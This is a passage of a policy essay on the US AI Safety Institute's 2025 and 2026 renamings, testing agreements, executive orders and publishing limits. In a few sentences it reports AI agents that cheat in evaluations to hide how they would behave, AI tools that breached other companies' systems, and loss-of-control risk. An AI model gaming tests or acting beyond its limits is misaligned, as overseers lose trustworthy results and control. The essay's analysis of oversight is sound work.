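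Three newer proposals, none of which is law, go further. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. CAISI could become part of that regulator or supply it with test results, and either way its findings could help stop a release.

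## What the renaming changed

When the change was announced in June 2025, supporters of the institute were relieved that its work would continue under a name the administration could accept. Critics thought that dropping "safety" meant new priorities. The administration said it was fixing an office that had served censorship and regulation. Events in 2026 give some evidence on each view.

### The same work under a new name

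Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had opposed the layoffs at NIST, welcomed the change. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Lutnick's statement kept the institute's main testing work. The institute had nearly lost its staff in February, and it might have been closed if it had not been renamed.

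In its March 2025 submission, IAPS accepted that the government might restructure or replace the institute, as long as one office remained the "center of gravity" for testing and standards. It also wanted the White House to name a main point of contact for developers willing to have their models tested, so they would not face a "byzantine and uncoordinated maze" of agencies. Lutnick made CAISI that point of contact three months later.

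By these standards, the renamed office was close to what IAPS had asked for. The biggest difference was in its foreign work. IAPS wanted the office to engage with other countries' AI institutes, while Lutnick wanted it to guard against foreign regulation.

Wildeford doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the renaming itself, or on the government's decisions about the office in 2026. His closest statement is his response to the AI Action Plan in July 2025. In a comment published on behalf of IAPS, he said he was "pleased that the Administration is taking AI security and reliability seriously", but called the plan "just the beginning" and promised to hold the administration to a high standard. In separate comments for IAPS, he liked the plan's description of AI as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. His one warning there was about AI chips.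 Smugglers had reportedly taken more than $1 billion worth into China while officials were writing the plan, and he thought this should be "a full red alert".

These remarks are weak evidence that the office's work had survived, because Wildeford was reacting to a long plan in which CAISI was one part, and IAPS hoped to keep working with the administration. The 17 mentions of CAISI that his colleagues Ee and O'Brien counted are better evidence, since officials who wanted to weaken an office would be unlikely to give it so many jobs. But assigning a task in a plan is easy. Another colleague, Jenny Marron, pointed out that the three executive orders released with the plan covered only the parts that promote American AI, and she asked whether the security parts would get orders too.

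### A change of priorities

Paulo Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, reacted mildly at first. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *From Safety to Secure Innovation* that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis away from safety. But he noticed that Lutnick contradicted himself by promising that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and then promising to hold AI systems to national security standards.

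A month later he was much more critical. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argue that the institute started from the ideas that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science. They think "safety" implies a broad commitment to reduce harm, including long-term and catastrophic harm. Security work deals with problems that are easier to document and measure, so an office that concentrates on it could miss other harms. They also fear that CAISI will move closer to companies such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which see heavy regulation as a threat to American competitiveness.

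This worry is most serious for loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Lutnick didn't exclude this risk, but he didn't name it among his examples of the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI should focus on. A small office will probably start with the risks he named, and loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens. In 2024 US AISI had at least tested how well Claude could improve other AI models, which matters because a model that is good at AI research could help build its successors with little human involvement.

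Carvão and his co-authors also offer some less convincing evidence. They analysed 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan and found that 41% of those from big technology companies favoured faster development, while nearly 94% of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. But people who write to the government are not a random sample of the public, and we can't tell from the figures what CAISI would do.

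The co-authors also object to OpenAI's March 2025 request that the institute become a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, which they call "speed over scrutiny". However, IAPS asked for both a single point of contact and more testing that same month, and a single point of contact can make scrutiny easier as well as faster.

### The charge of censorship

The Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page describes the change as a plan to "reform" the office. Lutnick never gave an example of the censorship or regulation he had in mind, so his supporters have to supply that part of the argument.

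They could say that an office without legal powers can still put pressure on companies, because a developer that wants government contracts or fears new laws may treat an official's suggestion as an order. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to developers. It was also writing guidance on detecting synthetic content, which some people might see as a step towards officials policing what appears online. They could also cite Dean Ball's complaint that the Biden administration stretched the term "AI safety" too far.

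But there is little sign that the institute behaved this way, and Ball himself defended it. Lutnick also kept the voluntary agreements with developers, the institute's main way of influencing them. He had a good opportunity to end the agreements if he thought they were disguised regulation.

### New agreements after Mythos

On May 5, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, CAISI announced more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Carvão, these allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release, and to do targeted research. They settled when testing would happen, which Lutnick had left open in his statement. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Elizabeth Kelly had given much the same reason for putting the institute inside NIST.

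The agreements are the best evidence that the old work survived. The institute had two in 2024, and the center now had five. They also make the complaint about regulation harder to take seriously, because the administration expanded the practice it inherited. The administration's defenders can reply that Mythos made a speculative danger demonstrable, and that testing for cyberattack skills is much narrower than Biden's idea of safety.

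Carvão's criticism survives this better. An agreement gives CAISI access to a model, but doesn't settle which risks its staff will test for.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026) treated the order as a sharp turn in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order also answered Marron's question from the year before. The law firm Skadden stressed that the arrangement is voluntary, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), its lawyers advised developers to consider whether their release schedules leave room for an assessment of up to 30 days. They also thought the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

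The order gave the most sensitive new work to other agencies. According to the letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Their agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI has no part in any of this work, as the letter summarises it.

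IAPS had suggested in 2025 that the NSA write the classified cyber tests, so it could hardly object to the agency's involvement. But it had also wanted an office at NIST to be the hub. In early August, the White House finalised the cyber tests and planned to discuss them with the companies itself. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting, and that OpenAI and Google had reportedly been invited too. CAISI may well have helped behind the scenes. Still, although Lutnick had made it the industry's main contact, it no longer seemed central to the tests that mattered most to the White House.

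Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* in mid-October that the government still had not released the framework for its new system. Outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for UK AISI, which has found many of the flaws that American developers have acknowledged.

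The August tests also bear on the worry about loss of control. The White House finalised them days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. By then, AI systems acting outside their limits were a demonstrable risk. But according to Rozen, the tests measure hacking ability. A model's skill at hacking doesn't determine whether it follows its instructions, so a hacking score shows how much damage the model could do but not whether it is likely to get out of control.

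The center has done some work closer to this problem. NIST lists guidance from the center on preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and evaluation. The center's research blog also includes a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. A model that does this can hide how it would behave elsewhere. Carvão's worry was therefore partly justified, because the subject is still missing from the center's official list of risks, even though it hasn't disappeared from the center's work.

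### The halt on publishing

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted CAISI as national security concerns grew. The center was to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested on June 26 in a letter to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Budd supported the NSA's new role and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers build on CAISI's work. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

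CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack, and developers may share less if they expect CAISI to publish their models' weaknesses. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything. The 2024 report on Claude gave scores and described the tests without including the successful attacks, and Anthropic could see the findings before publication.

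A critic wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* that the work of NIST and CAISI was "now being censored". "Censored" is a strong word for a government limiting what its own office publishes, but Lutnick had himself complained about censorship when he introduced the new name, and within a year the White House was restricting the center's reports.

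The halt was partial. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, but the center's publication list shows that this was not true of all its research. The center published assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which were released in June and August. It also published its incident guidance and a draft document on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. The draft is open for comments until February 22, 2027.

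The public still gets mostly the results it least needs from a government office, such as tests of Z.ai's open models, which private researchers can also run. Those researchers usually can't test an unreleased American model or check a government finding about one. CAISI had kept most of its results private even before June, so the halt may have removed less than its critics suggest, but it did end the hope that the new agreements would lead to more openness.

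### A third name

The center changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The reason was Trump's plan to rename AI itself, which had little to do with the center. At a lunch with technology leaders on September 29, he said the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him explaining that "artificial" was the wrong word because the technology was "extreme" and "superior" intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled an executive order on super intelligence and an agreement with the industry the same day.

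NIST seems to have acted quickly. It last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon of September 30, and news agencies were using the center's new name by October 12. The exact date of the change is unclear, but it must have been around then.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The government now uses "SI" for ordinary AI as well, so the new name doesn't mean that the center has turned to more distant risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the six tasks Lutnick set when he turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include the focus on demonstrable risks and the order to resist foreign regulation.

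The September agreement with industry is more informative about the administration's priorities. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and suggested the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. He still preferred cooperation to regulation, even as his officials asked to see new models a month early.

### Answering to the White House

In October the administration began bringing the center closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government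 officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It said only that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

The center formally remains part of NIST. An informal reporting line is hard to prove, and it could mean anything from a weekly phone call to White House staff seeing every result first and deciding what happens to it.

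Some people think the change could help because a center close to the president might get more money, and its findings might have more influence than they did on the decision to restrict exports of Mythos. UK AISI has close ties to the British government and still finds flaws that companies publicly acknowledge.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury results that embarrass technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who served as a US science envoy for AI under Biden, fears that evaluations will become a political tool.

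A White House that controlled the tests could look for reasons to hold back a company it disliked, or keep quiet about a dangerous model from a company it favoured. Lutnick had already used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". The administration has also quarrelled with Anthropic over military contracts and removed a director of the center, reportedly because he used to work at Anthropic. There is no public evidence that it has misused the tests in either way.

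The publishing halt makes this fear harder to settle. When the center published its scores and methods, a developer or an independent researcher could check whether it had treated a model fairly. Without published results, even an honest evaluator cannot show that the White House didn't interfere with its findings.
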